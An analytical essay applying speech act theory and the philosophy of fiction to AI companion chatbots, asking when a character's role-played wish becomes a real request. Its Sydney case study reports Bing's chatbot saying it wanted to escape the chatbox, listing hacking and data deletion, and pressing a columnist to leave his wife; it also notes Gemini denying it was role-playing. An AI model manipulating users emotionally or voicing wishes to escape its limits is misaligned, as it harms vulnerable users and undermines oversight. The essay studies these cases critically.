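# When a role-played desire becomes a real request to act

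## Requests, pretence and frames: the ideas needed

A companion chatbot is a program that talks with a user as a character, such as a lover, a friend, a figure from a television series, or someone the user has invented. A language model writes the character's lines, which contain many wishes, pleas and invitations because characters in love stories and adventures want things. Many users treat these lines like dialogue in a play, but some have taken them seriously, and a few have acted on them.

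Suppose such a character writes, late in a long conversation, "I want you here with me tonight". One user plays along, typing that he is already climbing the stairs, and then goes to bed. Another takes it as a real request and looks up train times. Both read the same words, so the difference must come from something else. To explain it, we need speech act theory, which studies what people do by talking, as well as the philosophy of fiction and research on how people and animals signal that they are playing. All of this work began with living speakers, and whether a language model can ask for anything is a separate dispute.

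### Saying, asking and getting someone to come

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave speech act theory its basic vocabulary in lectures at Harvard in 1955. Sadock's handbook chapter *Speech Acts* sets out the three layers that Austin found in ordinary utterances. The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain sense and reference. For example, a woman writes to a man that she wants him to be in a certain place on a certain evening. The illocutionary act is what she does in saying this. She might be reporting a feeling, asking him to come, or complaining that he hasn't. The perlocutionary act is affecting someone's thoughts, feelings or actions by saying it. He may feel wanted or guilty, or buy a ticket, even if she intended none of this.

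Austin called the middle layer illocutionary force, and the words of a sentence don't determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Someone who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has promised nothing. Grammar doesn't determine the force either. "Enjoy your trip" is an imperative, but Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts* points out that it expresses a good wish and doesn't direct anyone to do anything.

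Force also depends on the hearer. Uptake is the hearer's recognition of an utterance as the kind of act it is, and some acts fail without a suitable response. I cannot bet you $100 on an election unless you accept the bet. Austin called this kind of failure a misfire. The speaker has said the words but has not performed the act. He distinguished it from an abuse, where the act takes place but is defective, as when someone makes a promise without intending to keep it.

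A user who hears "I want you here with me tonight" as a line in a story does not take it as a request to himself, and this is harmless. But a user can also take the line as a request when nobody has made one, and board a train because of it. The line then has the usual perlocutionary effect of a request without the illocutionary act that normally produces it.

### The conditions for a request

Austin's student John Searle tried to say exactly what has to hold for an utterance to be a request. Requests belong to a larger class that Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, calls directives: attempts by a speaker to get a hearer to do something. The attempt may be modest, as in an invitation, or fierce, as when someone insists. He writes the whole class as

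! ↑ W (H does A)

The exclamation mark stands for the attempt, W for the speaker's wanting, H for the hearer and A for a future action. The arrow marks what Searle calls direction of fit, which he explains with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops in a supermarket from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes, so the two lists end up identical. The detective can fix a mistake by correcting his list. But if the shopper buys pork chops when his list says bacon, changing the list won't help, because his job was to make the shopping match the words. A request works like the shopper's list. If the user is asked to come and stays at home, the request goes unmet, but it isn't false.

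In *Speech Acts* (1969) Searle had already given the conditions for a request one by one:

- The content is a future act by the hearer.
- The hearer is able to do it, and the speaker believes so. It is also not obvious to both of them that the hearer would do it anyway.
- The speaker wants the hearer to do it.
- The utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it.

The companion's sentence meets the first condition only indirectly, because being "here" is a state and the act is whatever would bring the user there. Whether the user is able to come is harder to settle, because it depends on where "here" is. No user can come to a tower in an invented kingdom, but if the character has mentioned a real street in a real city, a user might well be able to come, or at least to try.

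Searle treats the third condition, that the speaker wants the act done, as a sincerity condition. A speaker who lacks the desire still expresses it by asking. A host who invites a cousin to dinner only out of duty has still invited him. A program presumably has no desire for anyone's company, but even if we could be sure of that, it would make the program's request insincere without showing that there was no request. How to tell whether a speaker is sincere is a separate question.

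Permitting fits badly in Searle's list of directives. He notes that permitting something is not strictly trying to get anybody to do it, because the speaker only removes a restriction. This matters when the user proposes the action. If the user has just written "Shall I come to you tonight?", the answer "I want you here with me tonight" falls somewhere between permission and encouragement.

### From a stated wish to a request

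Taken literally, the sentence is a statement about the speaker's mind. Searle (1979) discusses a nearly identical sentence in *Indirect speech acts*, first published in 1975. Someone who says "I want you to do it" makes an indirect request, which means that they make a request by making a statement, and the request is the main point.

Searle's worked example is a question about passing the salt, for which he spells out ten steps of reasoning. Fewer will do for the companion's sentence. Heard as ordinary talk between two people, it would lead the hearer along this path:

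1. She has told him that she wants him there tonight.
2. People in conversation generally say things that have some point, so she has a reason for telling him.
3. A report on her feelings is unlikely to be all of it, because the feeling concerns something he might do.
4. Her wanting him to come is the very thing that a sincere request to come would require.
5. He is able to come, and both of them know it.
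6. She has therefore drawn attention to one condition of a request in a setting where the others hold, and she is probably asking him to come.

Stating a wish is a standard way to make a request because having the wish is a condition of the request. Sadock credits the linguists David Gordon and George Lakoff with noticing in 1971 that a speaker can make an indirect request by asserting a sincerity condition that concerns the speaker, as in "I want you to come", or by questioning a condition that concerns the hearer, as in "Can you come?" "Do I want you to come?" doesn't work as a request, since the hearer is in no position to know what the speaker wants.

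The conclusion holds only if every step holds. When a sailor in mid-ocean writes "I want you here with me tonight" to his wife, he is not asking her to come to him. Step 5 fails, and both of them know it, so she reads the sentence as an expression of longing.

A speaker can show a hope, even on purpose, without suggesting anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the question "Do you intend to quit smoking?", which a smoker may hear as a suggestion that he quit, though the speaker has perhaps only shown a hope that he will. Rod Bertolet goes further and argues that every alleged indirect speech act only indicates what the speaker hopes or wants. Mary Kate McGowan and colleagues have defended indirect speech acts against him, and he has replied. According to the encyclopedia, an indirect request exists only if the speaker intends one and the hearer could feasibly discern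 the intention. That is a demanding standard to apply to a chatbot, but the difference between a request and an expressed desire may be slight for the user, because someone in love who learns that he is wanted somewhere has a reason to go even if nobody has asked him.

People's replies partly show how they understood such sentences. *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979) tested a model of this in five experiments involving telephone calls to 950 local merchants. On this model, an indirect act has a literal meaning and a further meaning that depends on it, and a cooperative reply must address at least the further meaning. Asked "Can you tell me what time it is?", a person may say "Yes, I can, it's six" or just "It's six", but "Yes, I can" alone would be odd. In a study that Clark reports, 31 of 61 students answered both parts. By the same reasoning, a user who replies "I want that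 too" has answered a statement of feeling, while one who replies "I can be there by nine" has answered a request. In role-play, however, "I can be there by nine" may itself be a line in the story, so actually packing a bag is much better evidence that the user understood the sentence as a real request.

Clark also notes that the form is blunt. A hearer asked "Can you lend me $100?" can get out of it by saying he doesn't have the money, but "I want you to lend me $100" offers no such way out, and a speaker can use it to flaunt authority. Between lovers the tone is different, but the hearer still feels pressure, because refusing would disappoint a wish the other has just declared.

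### Pretending to ask

The discussion so far has assumed that the sentence is meant in earnest. *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (Searle, 1975) gives the most influential account of what changes in fiction. A newspaper reporter who writes that officials rejected a plan commits herself to the truth of that claim, needs evidence for it, and lies if she doesn't believe it. A novelist who writes that a lieutenant pottered in a Dublin garden in 1916 takes on none of these commitments. The words have their usual meanings in both cases, so Searle explains the difference by saying that the novelist is pretending to make an assertion.

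Searle separates two senses of "pretend". A man who pretends to be President Nixon to get past the Secret Service is deceiving them, but a man who pretends to be Nixon in a game of charades deceives no one. Fiction is pretence in the charades sense. It is made possible by conventions that suspend the normal rules tying words to the world. Searle adds that fiction would look like lying to someone who did not know these conventions.

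People pretend to do a large thing by really doing smaller things that belong to it. Children "drive" a parked car by really sitting in it and turning the wheel. In fiction the speech act is pretended but the utterance is real, so Searle holds that no property of a text's grammar or meaning marks it as fiction. This matters more for requests sent over chat than for most pretending. Anyone close enough to a stage punch can see that it stops short of the jaw, but a pretended written request puts the same words on the screen as a real one.

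A companion character is more like a role in a play than a character in a novel. In Searle's account, a play's text is like a recipe for pretending, and the actor who follows it pretends to be someone and to perform that person's speech acts. A character description written by a company or a user is much like such a recipe. On this reading, when the character says "I want you here with me tonight", it makes a pretended request through a pretended statement, and the user has not received a request.

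The same essay qualifies this in two ways. First, fiction is rarely entirely fictional. Sherlock Holmes is invented, but Baker Street and Paddington Station are real, and Conan Doyle would have made a mistake if he had sent Holmes from one to the other by an impossible route. Searle tests what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. So if a character gives a street and a house number, it makes sense to ask whether the address is wrong, whereas it makes no sense to ask that about the tower in the invented kingdom. Second, Searle allows that an author can perform a serious speech act by means of the pretended ones, as when a novel conveys a message that it never states. He admits that there is no general theory of how this works. But if a novel can convey a real assertion, it is hard to see why a role-play could not convey a real request.

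Searle's account is awkward to apply to chatbots because he makes the author's intentions decide whether something is fiction. With a companion, it is unclear whose intentions those would be: the company's, the user's, or those of whatever in the model might play that part. Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, which *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) applies to companions, depends much less on the author. Walton compares fiction to children's games with props. In a game of doctors, a cup serves as a stethoscope, and the players are to imagine that it is one. A novel is a more elaborate prop that prescribes what readers are to imagine, and whatever it prescribes is true in the story. A reader of *The Idiot* who denies that Myshkin has epilepsy has therefore got the novel wrong.

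Voinea and colleagues call a chatbot's text a responsive prop. A user can steer the story and then follow where the replies take it, whereas Dostoevsky's readers cannot warn Myshkin of anything. Their example is Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo and chose his temperament. The program's replies then added two other lovers. She told a reporter that she didn't believe Leo was real, but that his effects on her life were. Walton's account allows for this. A viewer of a film about deadly snakes feels something very like fear while believing himself perfectly safe, and a user may feel wanted without believing that anyone wants him. Strong feeling is therefore poor evidence that a user has mistaken the story for fact. However, Voinea and colleagues quote few users, and people who can explain to an interviewer that they are pretending may not be the ones most at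 risk.

Walton also holds that a participant in a game of make-believe must at least regard himself as subject to its rules. A user who doesn't know there is a game does not meet this condition. For him the text prescribes no imaginings, and he reads "I want you here with me tonight" as an ordinary message.

Gregory Currie, in *The Nature of Fiction* (1990), keeps the author's intention but drops the claim that the author is pretending. In his view a storyteller performs a genuine speech act of a special kind. She intends her audience to make believe what her sentences describe, and to do so because they recognise this intention. Searle had rejected any special speech act of storytelling because it would give every word a second, fictional meaning. The objection looks weak, since one sentence can already be a prediction or a threat with no change in what its words mean. If Currie is right,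 the companion's sentence does carry a real invitation, which is to imagine being wanted in that room tonight. The user who looks up trains has then recognised the invitation but mistaken it for an invitation to travel there.

### A story with the user in it

When Juliet asks Romeo for something, the audience understands that she is addressing a character in the play, not them. In companion role-play, the user is often a character too, so the request can be addressed to them. *Video Games as Self-Involving Interactive Fictions* (Robson and Meskin, 2016) describes fictions that are about the people who take part in them, because they take part. A player says "I crossed the river", where a reader would say "she crossed the river". The paper's main examples are video games, but the description suits companions at least as well, because users often play themselves, with their own names, jobs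 and homes.

The word "you" in the companion's sentence then refers to a real person, just as "Baker Street" refers to a real street. A request to the user's counterpart in the story has the same addressee and wording as a request to the user. In a game with a dragon, the requested action differs from anything the player could do in real life, because the dragon exists only in the game. But a person can come to see somebody tonight in a story or in real life, so only the participants' understanding of what they are doing distinguishes the two requests.

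### "This is play"

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson called such an understanding a frame. In *A Theory of Play and Fantasy* (1955), he described watching young monkeys play at fighting at the San Francisco zoo. Their movements resembled combat, but a human observer could tell that they weren't fighting, and evidently so could the monkeys. Bateson concluded that they must be exchanging some signal that meant "this is play". Under that signal, a nip stands for a bite but doesn't convey the hostility that a bite would. Similarly, a pretended request stands for a request but doesn't convey that somebody is trying to bring the user to a certain place.

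Monkeys can signal that they are playing through posture, gait and the softness of the nip. In a text chat, the signal has to be in the text, and a remark such as "this is only a story" can itself be part of the story. Bateson also noticed a less stable kind of game, built around the question "is this play?", and gave the hazing of initiates as an example. An AI companion that insists it is real when asked draws the user into this kind of game, whether or not anyone designed it to.

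In *Frame Analysis* (1974), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished two ways in which an activity can differ from what it appears to be. In a keying, the participants model what they do on an activity that already has a meaning, such as a fight or a courtship, and they all understand that they are doing something different. Rehearsals and play-fights are keyings. In a fabrication, one side manages the scene to give the other a false belief about what is going on. Fabrications range from surprise parties to confidence tricks. Of Searle's two Nixons, the one at charades is part of a keying and the one at the White House gate is part of a fabrication.

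Goffman also discussed mistakes, where someone gets the frame wrong though nobody meant to mislead him. This third possibility is especially important in companion chat, where a user may set up a keying himself and, over weeks, stop treating it as one. Frame decay is this gradual loss of the understanding that the talk is fiction. There may be no single message in the transcript where it happens.

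### What the sentence could be

When a companion character writes "I want you here with me tonight", the sentence could be any of these:

- A move in a shared story. The character asks, the user's counterpart comes or stays away, and the person at the keyboard has only to imagine it.
- An expression of longing, like the sailor's letter, which asks for nothing even inside the story.
- A request to stay in the chat. "Here" is the conversation, and the user can comply without getting up. Complying in the story and complying in fact are then the same act.
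- An answer to a plan that the user already had, which permits or encourages it. The plan may reach well beyond the story.
- A request for action in the world that the story conveys, with a real place or a real deadline supplying what the ability condition needs.
- An apparent request to someone who isn't playing, because he never knew that the talk was fiction or has lost hold of the fact. There may be no request on the speaker's side, but he hears one, and he packs a bag.

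## The actor who shouts "Fire!": can words alone show that a speaker means it?

A user who cannot tell whether a character's request is real or part of the role-play might ask the character if it means what it wrote. The answer "I really mean it" would not settle the question, because a character in a love story would write that too.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1997) describes the same problem on a stage in *Komunikacja i konwencje*, the Polish translation of his essay "Communication and Convention". An actor in a scene about a fire has to imitate, as convincingly as he can, a man warning others. He shouts "Fire!" and adds, as the script requires, "I mean it! Look at the smoke!" Then a real fire breaks out. The actor tries to warn the audience with the same words, but they stay in their seats.

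### Why a special sign would not help

Davidson aimed the story at Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher who held that a general convention governs statements. Under this convention, when someone utters a declarative sentence outside certain special contexts, we assume he intends to say something true. Davidson answers that a sentence keeps its meaning when a speaker uses it to tell a joke, relieve boredom or finish a rhyme. So the conventions that give words their meaning can't turn an utterance into an assertion, and Dummett needs a further convention for that.

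If there were a convention for showing that a speaker means what he says, people could express it with a sign. The logician Gottlob Frege invented such a sign for his notation, a mark placed in front of a sentence to show that the writer asserts it. Davidson imagines giving this mark to the actor. It would be useless, because the actor would already have been using it when he was only playing the scene.

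Perhaps the stage suspends the convention, so that nothing said on it counts as an assertion. Davidson replies that we could then create a sign for the convention of acting too, and that no actor or director would use it. This seems weaker than his first point. Theatres do display something like that sign, a curtain and a raised stage, and audiences understand it. The actor's difficulty is that he can't cancel it when he means what he says.

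A liar, unlike an actor, does assert something, but he doesn't believe it. A word meant to certify belief would be useless, because every liar would say it too. Davidson concludes that there is no convention of sincerity, because no convention can link what a speaker can always hide to what he must do in public. Weiss (2002), in *Mood, force and convention*, summarises the general objection that if conventions made an utterance an assertion, a prankster or an actor could use them to appear to assert something when he wasn't.

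Davidson extends the argument to orders, questions and promises, and it applies equally to requests. When a companion character writes "I mean it", the request may still be pretended, like the actor's warning, or it may be real but insincere.

### Replies on behalf of convention

Dummett has a partial defence. Green, in *Assertion and Convention*, distinguishes two readings of Dummett's claim. On the strong reading, deliberately uttering a sentence that expresses some content is enough to assert it. Sarcasm refutes this: someone who says "That was brilliant" to a companion who has just spilled lighter fluid on the last of the food is not asserting that it was brilliant. On the weak reading, the hearers must also recognise that the speaker is invoking the convention. Davidson's story is consistent with the weak reading, because the theatre audience doesn't recognise the actor as invoking the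 convention, so Dummett can agree that the actor has failed to assert anything. But Dummett hasn't explained how the audience could recognise a real assertion.

Other defenders look to force indicators, which are words or grammatical forms that show what kind of act a speaker is performing. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding "please" to "Can you pass the salt?" means it can only be read as a request. Green argues that no natural language could contain a device whose mere use is enough to perform a speech act, since jokers, storytellers and people testing microphones will use it too. He does allow for weaker indicators, where a speaker who uses one in performing some speech act thereby performs at least one other.

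The weaker indicators don't help the actor, because a person rehearsing lines utters meaningful words without performing any speech act. They can help a hearer who already knows that the speaker is in earnest to tell which speech act he is performing. If a companion writes "Please come to me tonight", the "please" makes it fairly clear that this is a request and not just an expression of longing, but it does so equally inside and outside the story.

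Kölbel, in *Literal force* (2009), goes further in defending convention and drops the speaker's intentions altogether. A footballer can commit a foul without meaning to, because a certain kind of tackle during a match counts as a foul under the rules. Kölbel argues that, under the rules of language, uttering the right type of sentence during a conversation likewise counts as asserting, commanding or asking. He applies this even to jokes. In an example Green quotes, an office worker tells a colleague over lunch that their stingy boss will now hand out lunch packs and deduct the cost from their pay. The joke works best if the colleague believes it for a moment, and Kölbel thinks the best explanation is that the worker did assert it, although it ends up counting as a prank. Green remarks that Kölbel cannot be trying to explain the ordinary concept of assertion.

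The football view is attractive for chatbots because we could call a program's sentence a request without first having to find an intention in the program. But the rule about fouls applies only during a match. The theatre audience doesn't know whether the actor has stopped performing and started talking to them, and a user can have the same doubt about a chatbot's character. Kölbel's rules might determine what the speaker has done without giving the hearer any way to find out.

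Wyatt, in *Failing to Do Things with Words*, agrees that no added word removes the ambiguity. Even "literally" fails, since people use it to exaggerate, as when they say a cockroach was literally as big as a cat. But she thinks the actor is better off than Davidson suggests. By one convention, his words warn the hearers. By another, they portray a character who is warning people, and this second convention works only because the first exists. The stage, the tickets and the man's known profession make the second more prominent, so the audience misses the warning. A determined actor might still get through by repeating himself until someone in the audience took up the cry, or by jumping down among them. Wyatt grants that either move could be part of the play, but no speaker is guaranteed to be understood.

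Wyatt was writing about the refusal of sex. The philosopher Rae Langton had compared Davidson's actor to a woman whose "no" a man fails to recognise as a refusal, and also to a black South African marking a ballot paper under apartheid. Wyatt objects to the second comparison. Everyone could see that the South African meant to vote, but the law gave his mark no effect. The actor has a suitable procedure for warning people, but they can't tell that he is using it.

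### Has the actor warned anyone?

When the actor shouts "Fire!" before the real fire, he presumably isn't warning the audience. Like Searle, some philosophers of theatre hold that actors only pretend to perform illocutionary acts such as warning, and they add that no other account is tenable. The fire scene shows why this view is appealing. If the actor really warned the audience, he would be giving a false alarm every night. If he merely uttered words, like someone testing a microphone, it would be hard to explain how the audience knows that one character has warned another. Critics reply that actors can enact a character without pretending at all (an actor who plays a singer may really sing), and *Watching Actors* (2010) also defends a distinction between acting and pretending. But these critics can still deny that the actor has warned the audience.

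Once the theatre is burning, the actor has stopped pretending. Whether he warns anyone depends on whether a warning requires uptake, meaning that the audience recognizes it as a warning. Austin thought it does, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, such a requirement is less plausible for assertion. If Bill says that the station is closed after Lisa has left the room, he hasn't told her, but he may still have asserted it. By the same reasoning, the actor asserts that there is a fire but fails to warn the audience. Wyatt mentions other philosophers who deny that uptake is generally necessary, and they could say that the actor did warn the audience, who ignored him.

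The opposite mistake matters most for companions. Green imagines rehearsing a gangster's lines from *Guys and Dolls* while somebody hides in his closet and takes every word for Green's own opinion. Green knows the listener is there and, out of spite, wants to fool him. Even so, he says, he has only made as if to assert the lines. A user who takes a character's pretended request for a real one makes the same mistake as the listener.

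### How much a marker is worth

Davidson's argument rules out any sign that guarantees a speaker means what they say, but a sign can still be good evidence. How good it is depends heavily on how often people use it when they are only playing. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose that 1 in 100 utterances is earnest and the rest are played. Speakers add a marker such as "I mean it" to 95% of the earnest utterances and to 1% of the played ones. Out of 10,000 utterances, 100 are earnest, and 95 of these carry the marker. Of the 9,900 played ones, 99 carry it. A hearer who meets the marker is therefore hearing one of 194 utterances, of which 95 are earnest:

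95 / (95 + 99) ≈ 49%

The marker has raised the chance of earnestness from 1% to about 49%, which is a large change, although the hearer would still do about as well by tossing a coin. Now suppose that authors find the marker dramatic and give it to their characters in 60% of played utterances. That makes 5,940 played utterances with the marker, and the same sum gives

95 / (95 + 5,940) ≈ 1.6%

Earnest speakers are using the marker exactly as often as before. It has lost nearly all its value because of what the characters do.

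| Share of played utterances with the marker | Chance that a marked utterance is earnest |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 60% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 1% |

In the last row, characters use the marker as often as earnest speakers do, so the audience can't learn from it whether the speaker means it. Adding more markers doesn't help much either. Two would be much stronger evidence than one if they occurred independently, but an author who gives a desperate character "I mean it" will probably also give him "I swear".

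Whether to act depends on the stakes as well as the probability. A theatregoer might sensibly leave at a 1.6% chance that the fire is real, because burning to death is so much worse than missing the second act. But anyone who followed this rule would have to walk out of every play with a fire in it.

### Signs the play does not control

In practice people get round the problem by using exit signals, which are meant to show whether the words before or after them belong to the fiction. The useful ones come from outside the story. If the house lights come up and the stage manager walks on to ask everyone to leave, most of the audience will go. On a film set, the director's "cut" ends the scene, and an actress who was sobbing can ask for her coat. In live role-play, where players act out their characters in person, a group may agree on a safe word before the game begins. They pick a word that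 no character has any reason to use, because a prisoner in the story might well say "stop" or "let me go".

These signals stay reliable because people almost never use them in play, which puts them near the top row of the table, but people have to keep reserving them for real use. The stage manager's duty is to the theatre rather than the plot. Players agree on the safe word while everyone is plainly out of role, and a player who used it to make a scene more exciting would annoy the others and might not be invited back.

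A safe word also works differently from "I mean it", which reports the speaker's state of mind. By agreement, saying the safe word stops the game even if the speaker is joking, just as Kölbel's footballer has committed a foul whatever he intended. The other players don't have to judge her sincerity before they obey. Convention does here what Davidson says it can't do for assertion, and his point about liars matters much less, since a liar can use the word only to interrupt the game.

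Such signals can still fail. A director may bring up the house lights for effect or plant an actor among the ushers, and each production that does so gives audiences a reason to ignore the same signal next time. In a film about film-making, "cut" can be a scripted line. In Shakespeare's *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Snug the joiner, playing a lion, reassures the ladies that he is really Snug, but this reassurance is also scripted, and the man saying it is an actor playing Snug.

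Safe words have weaknesses of their own. A latecomer may not have learned the word, and a frightened player may not manage to say it. More seriously, a player who no longer realizes he is in a game won't think to use the safe word to leave it, although he may need it more than anyone else.

### One stream of text

With most companions, the same model writes both the character's lines and any remarks from outside the story, and both appear in the same window. People who role-play online often put asides in brackets or label them "OOC", for "out of character". A model can use these marks when it leaves the role to talk to the user about the real situation, but it can just as easily write a character who uses them. If a companion writes, "I'm stepping out of the story now, and I really do want you to come", the user can't tell from the words alone whether it has left the role, just as an audience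 can't tell when an actor shouts "I mean it". In one reported case, Google's Gemini denied to a user that it was role-playing.

The actor could jump off the stage to show he meant it, and his audience could smell the smoke. A chatbot that only writes text can't take any physical action to show that it means what it says. The user can check whether a street the character named exists, but finding it on a map doesn't show that anyone has really asked him to go there.

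A sincere attempt to bring the user back has the same problem. "This is only a story, please don't travel" may be what he needs to read, but it arrives in the character's voice, and a user who believes in the character may decide that the company made her say it. The model also has to interpret the user. *Mood and force in defeasible arguments* treats working out the force of an utterance as a difficult task for conversational AI, because grammatical mood doesn't consistently indicate force.

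A company can do something like raising the house lights by putting a notice in a part of the screen that the model cannot write to. The notice works only if the character cannot imitate it and the user trusts the app over the character about what is going on.

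## Bing's Sydney, 2023: who is asking when a model says what it wants?

In February 2023 Microsoft let a group of testers try a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI language model. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked with the chatbot for two hours. By the end it was writing that he didn't love his wife and needed to be with it instead. The *Times* published the transcript.

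Nobody had set Bing up as a companion, and Roose knew he was talking to a program, so the remaining question is whether the chatbot asked him for anything.

### From "I want to be alive" to "you need to be with me"

Roose began with mild questions about whether the chatbot would like to see images and which requests upset it. Pringle (2023) recounts in *‘I want to be alive 😈’* that Roose then asked whether it had a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of themselves that people hide and repress. Hockaday, in *Rogue AI chatbot declares love for user*, describes this as a request to answer in a hypothetical personality. The chatbot asked Roose not to judge it and said it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, to make its own rules and to "escape the chatbox". It also listed destructive things it would do if it gave in to its shadow self, such as hacking websites and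 deleting data, and then accused Roose of manipulating it with his questions.

Up to this point, the chatbot's wishes had been part of the exercise Roose proposed, and none of them required anything from him. Then it offered him a secret. It wrote that its name was really Sydney, and added "I want to be with you". This wish was stated without an "if", and it could come true only if Roose cooperated. Sydney was the developers' code name for the project, so the performance now included a real detail, much as the Holmes stories include Baker Street.

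*Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist* (Pringle, 2023) describes the rest of the conversation. The chatbot told Roose it loved him and pressed him on whether he believed, trusted and liked it. He said he didn't understand, and asked if it was love-bombing him, which means showering someone with affection to control them. He pointed out that it didn't know his name and that he was married. It replied that he was married but not happy. When he said he was happily married, it wrote that he and his wife had just had a boring Valentine's Day. Then it wrote, "You need to be with me, because I need to be with you."

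With that line the wish became urging, because in "You need to be with me" the speaker is no longer just reporting a feeling, as in "I want to be with you", but telling Roose what he has to do. Searle counted giving the hearer a reason to act, as in "You should leave immediately", among the standard ways of making an indirect request. Hockaday writes that the chatbot urged Roose to leave his wife. In the lines Pringle quotes, the chatbot never tells him outright to do so, but that isn't hard to infer when it has just told him that his marriage is loveless and that he needs to be with someone else.

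Roose tried several times to change the subject. According to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), when he asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then wrote that it just wanted to love him and be loved by him. He said on his podcast that he couldn't sleep that night.

### Microsoft shortens the conversation

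Other testers had already reported strange replies, and the Bing team published an explanation the night before Roose's article appeared. In passages quoted by the technology news site GeekWire, the team said the problems tended to occur in sessions of 15 or more questions. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend".

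Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* then announced a limit of five chat turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Users had to clear the context at the end of each session so the model started afresh. The company said most people found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft later allowed six turns and let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies. By April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) called the problem "conversational drift", which researchers have since measured inside other models. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president of the company, told NPR that there had been a handful of such cases among about a million testers, and that Microsoft hadn't expected people to chat for hours.

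The cap made it harder for a fiction to build up, but it didn't show users which of Bing's words were part of one. Such a limit is workable for a search engine, but a companion app that ended every conversation after five messages would have few customers.

### Four tests for a request

Philosophers disagree about what makes an utterance one kind of speech act rather than another. Their proposed criteria include the speaker's intention, the hearer's uptake, the commitments the speaker takes on, and the utterance's function. Nearly all the work on chatbots applies these criteria to assertion, because people worry about chatbots stating falsehoods. Each criterion needs to be somewhat different for requests.

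| Criterion | For an assertion | For a request |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | To get the hearer to believe something | To get the hearer to do something |
| Uptake | The hearer recognises a claim | The hearer recognises that someone is asking |
| Commitments | To defend the claim, or retract it if it proves false | To have a reason for asking, to do one's own part if the hearer agrees, and to answer for the result |
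| Function | To pass on true information | To bring about the hearer's action |

### Did anything intend Roose to leave?

Paul Grice gave the classic account of communicative intentions in 1957. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* how it applies to assertion. The speaker intends the hearer to believe something, to recognise this intention, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. If we replace the belief with an action, Sydney would have had to intend Roose to leave his wife, to recognise this intention, and to leave partly because he recognised it.

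In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) collect several good reasons to doubt that a chatbot has intentions of this kind. Developers tune a chatbot to produce replies that score well on a reward model, which estimates how much human raters would like them. Nothing guarantees that the reward model will consistently favour texts that convey one particular message. It also reflects what raters liked on the whole, not what the current user believes or feels. Intentions also normally commit us to a course of action. Someone who has decided to catch the noon train, for example, stops considering lunches at half past twelve. It isn't clear that a chatbot's way of choosing words involves any such commitment.

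According to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), later published in *Nature*, the chatbot was playing a part when it wrote that it needed Roose. A language model continues a text in a way that is likely given the enormous amount of human writing it has learned from. If the text is a dialogue with a certain character, a likely continuation is something that character would say. The conversation keeps adding to the character, so a user can lead the model into a role that its designers never planned. Love triangles are common in stories, and a suitably prompted chatbot will begin to play the rejected lover. The paper cites Roose's article among its examples of such behaviour.

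They illustrate the point with the game of 20 questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can play without picking one, as long as each answer is consistent with the earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Sydney's love may have been like this. If Roose had been able to regenerate the reply to the news of his marriage, he might have got a gracious apology, whereas a person who really wanted him to leave his wife would still want that when asked to reply again.

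Shanahan and colleagues also argue that there is no authentic voice underneath the roles. On their view, Roose's question about a shadow self wrongly assumed that one existed, and the "secret" that followed did not reveal a hidden speaker. But their argument concerns base models, before the further training that companies use to give a chatbot a stable personality. Such training might turn a role into something closer to a settled disposition, which would make it harder to dismiss a wish as a passing line of role-play.

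The best evidence that Sydney had something like a purpose is that it returned to declaring its love after Roose changed the subject to buying a rake, as a person who wanted something might. It also produced new arguments as Roose rejected the old ones. But by then the model was continuing a text full of declarations of love, and Microsoft had said that Bing became repetitive in long sessions. A good improviser playing a rejected lover would also vary the arguments. Seeing whether Sydney stopped pleading once the user agreed would be better evidence, but Roose never agreed.

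The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite view. Stone and Stojnić quote their claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent that can desire things and give commands. Cappelen and Dever argue this from how well people make sense of chatbots by attributing such attitudes to them. Stone and Stojnić object that this leaves open what an intention to communicate would be in such a system, and where exactly Grice went wrong. The objection seems fair, since we would also expect such attributions to succeed if the model plays its characters well.

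### Wanting is harder to find than believing

Some of the arguments that chatbots can make assertions do not show that they can make requests. Williams and Bayne discuss the objection that assertion requires at least the capacity for belief. They answer it partly with experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns of activity in two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. By shifting the activity along these patterns, Marks and Tegmark made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is some evidence of states resembling beliefs, but a request requires a state resembling a desire about what the hearer will do.

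The closest thing to an intention that Williams and Bayne report is the "function vector", an internal state that represents a task such as translating from English to Spanish. Researchers can start or interrupt the task by manipulating this state. It resembles an intention in that it brings something about, but it brings about the model's own output, which is very different from wanting a columnist to leave his wife.

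Williams and Bayne quote Bernard Williams, who argued that assertion is tied to deciding to say something that does or does not mirror what one believes. By the same reasoning, only a speaker that can want things can ask insincerely. Searle's host, who invites his cousin out of duty, meets this condition because he wants many things, even though his cousin's company isn't one of them. If Sydney had no wants, its urging was neither a sincere request nor an insincere one.

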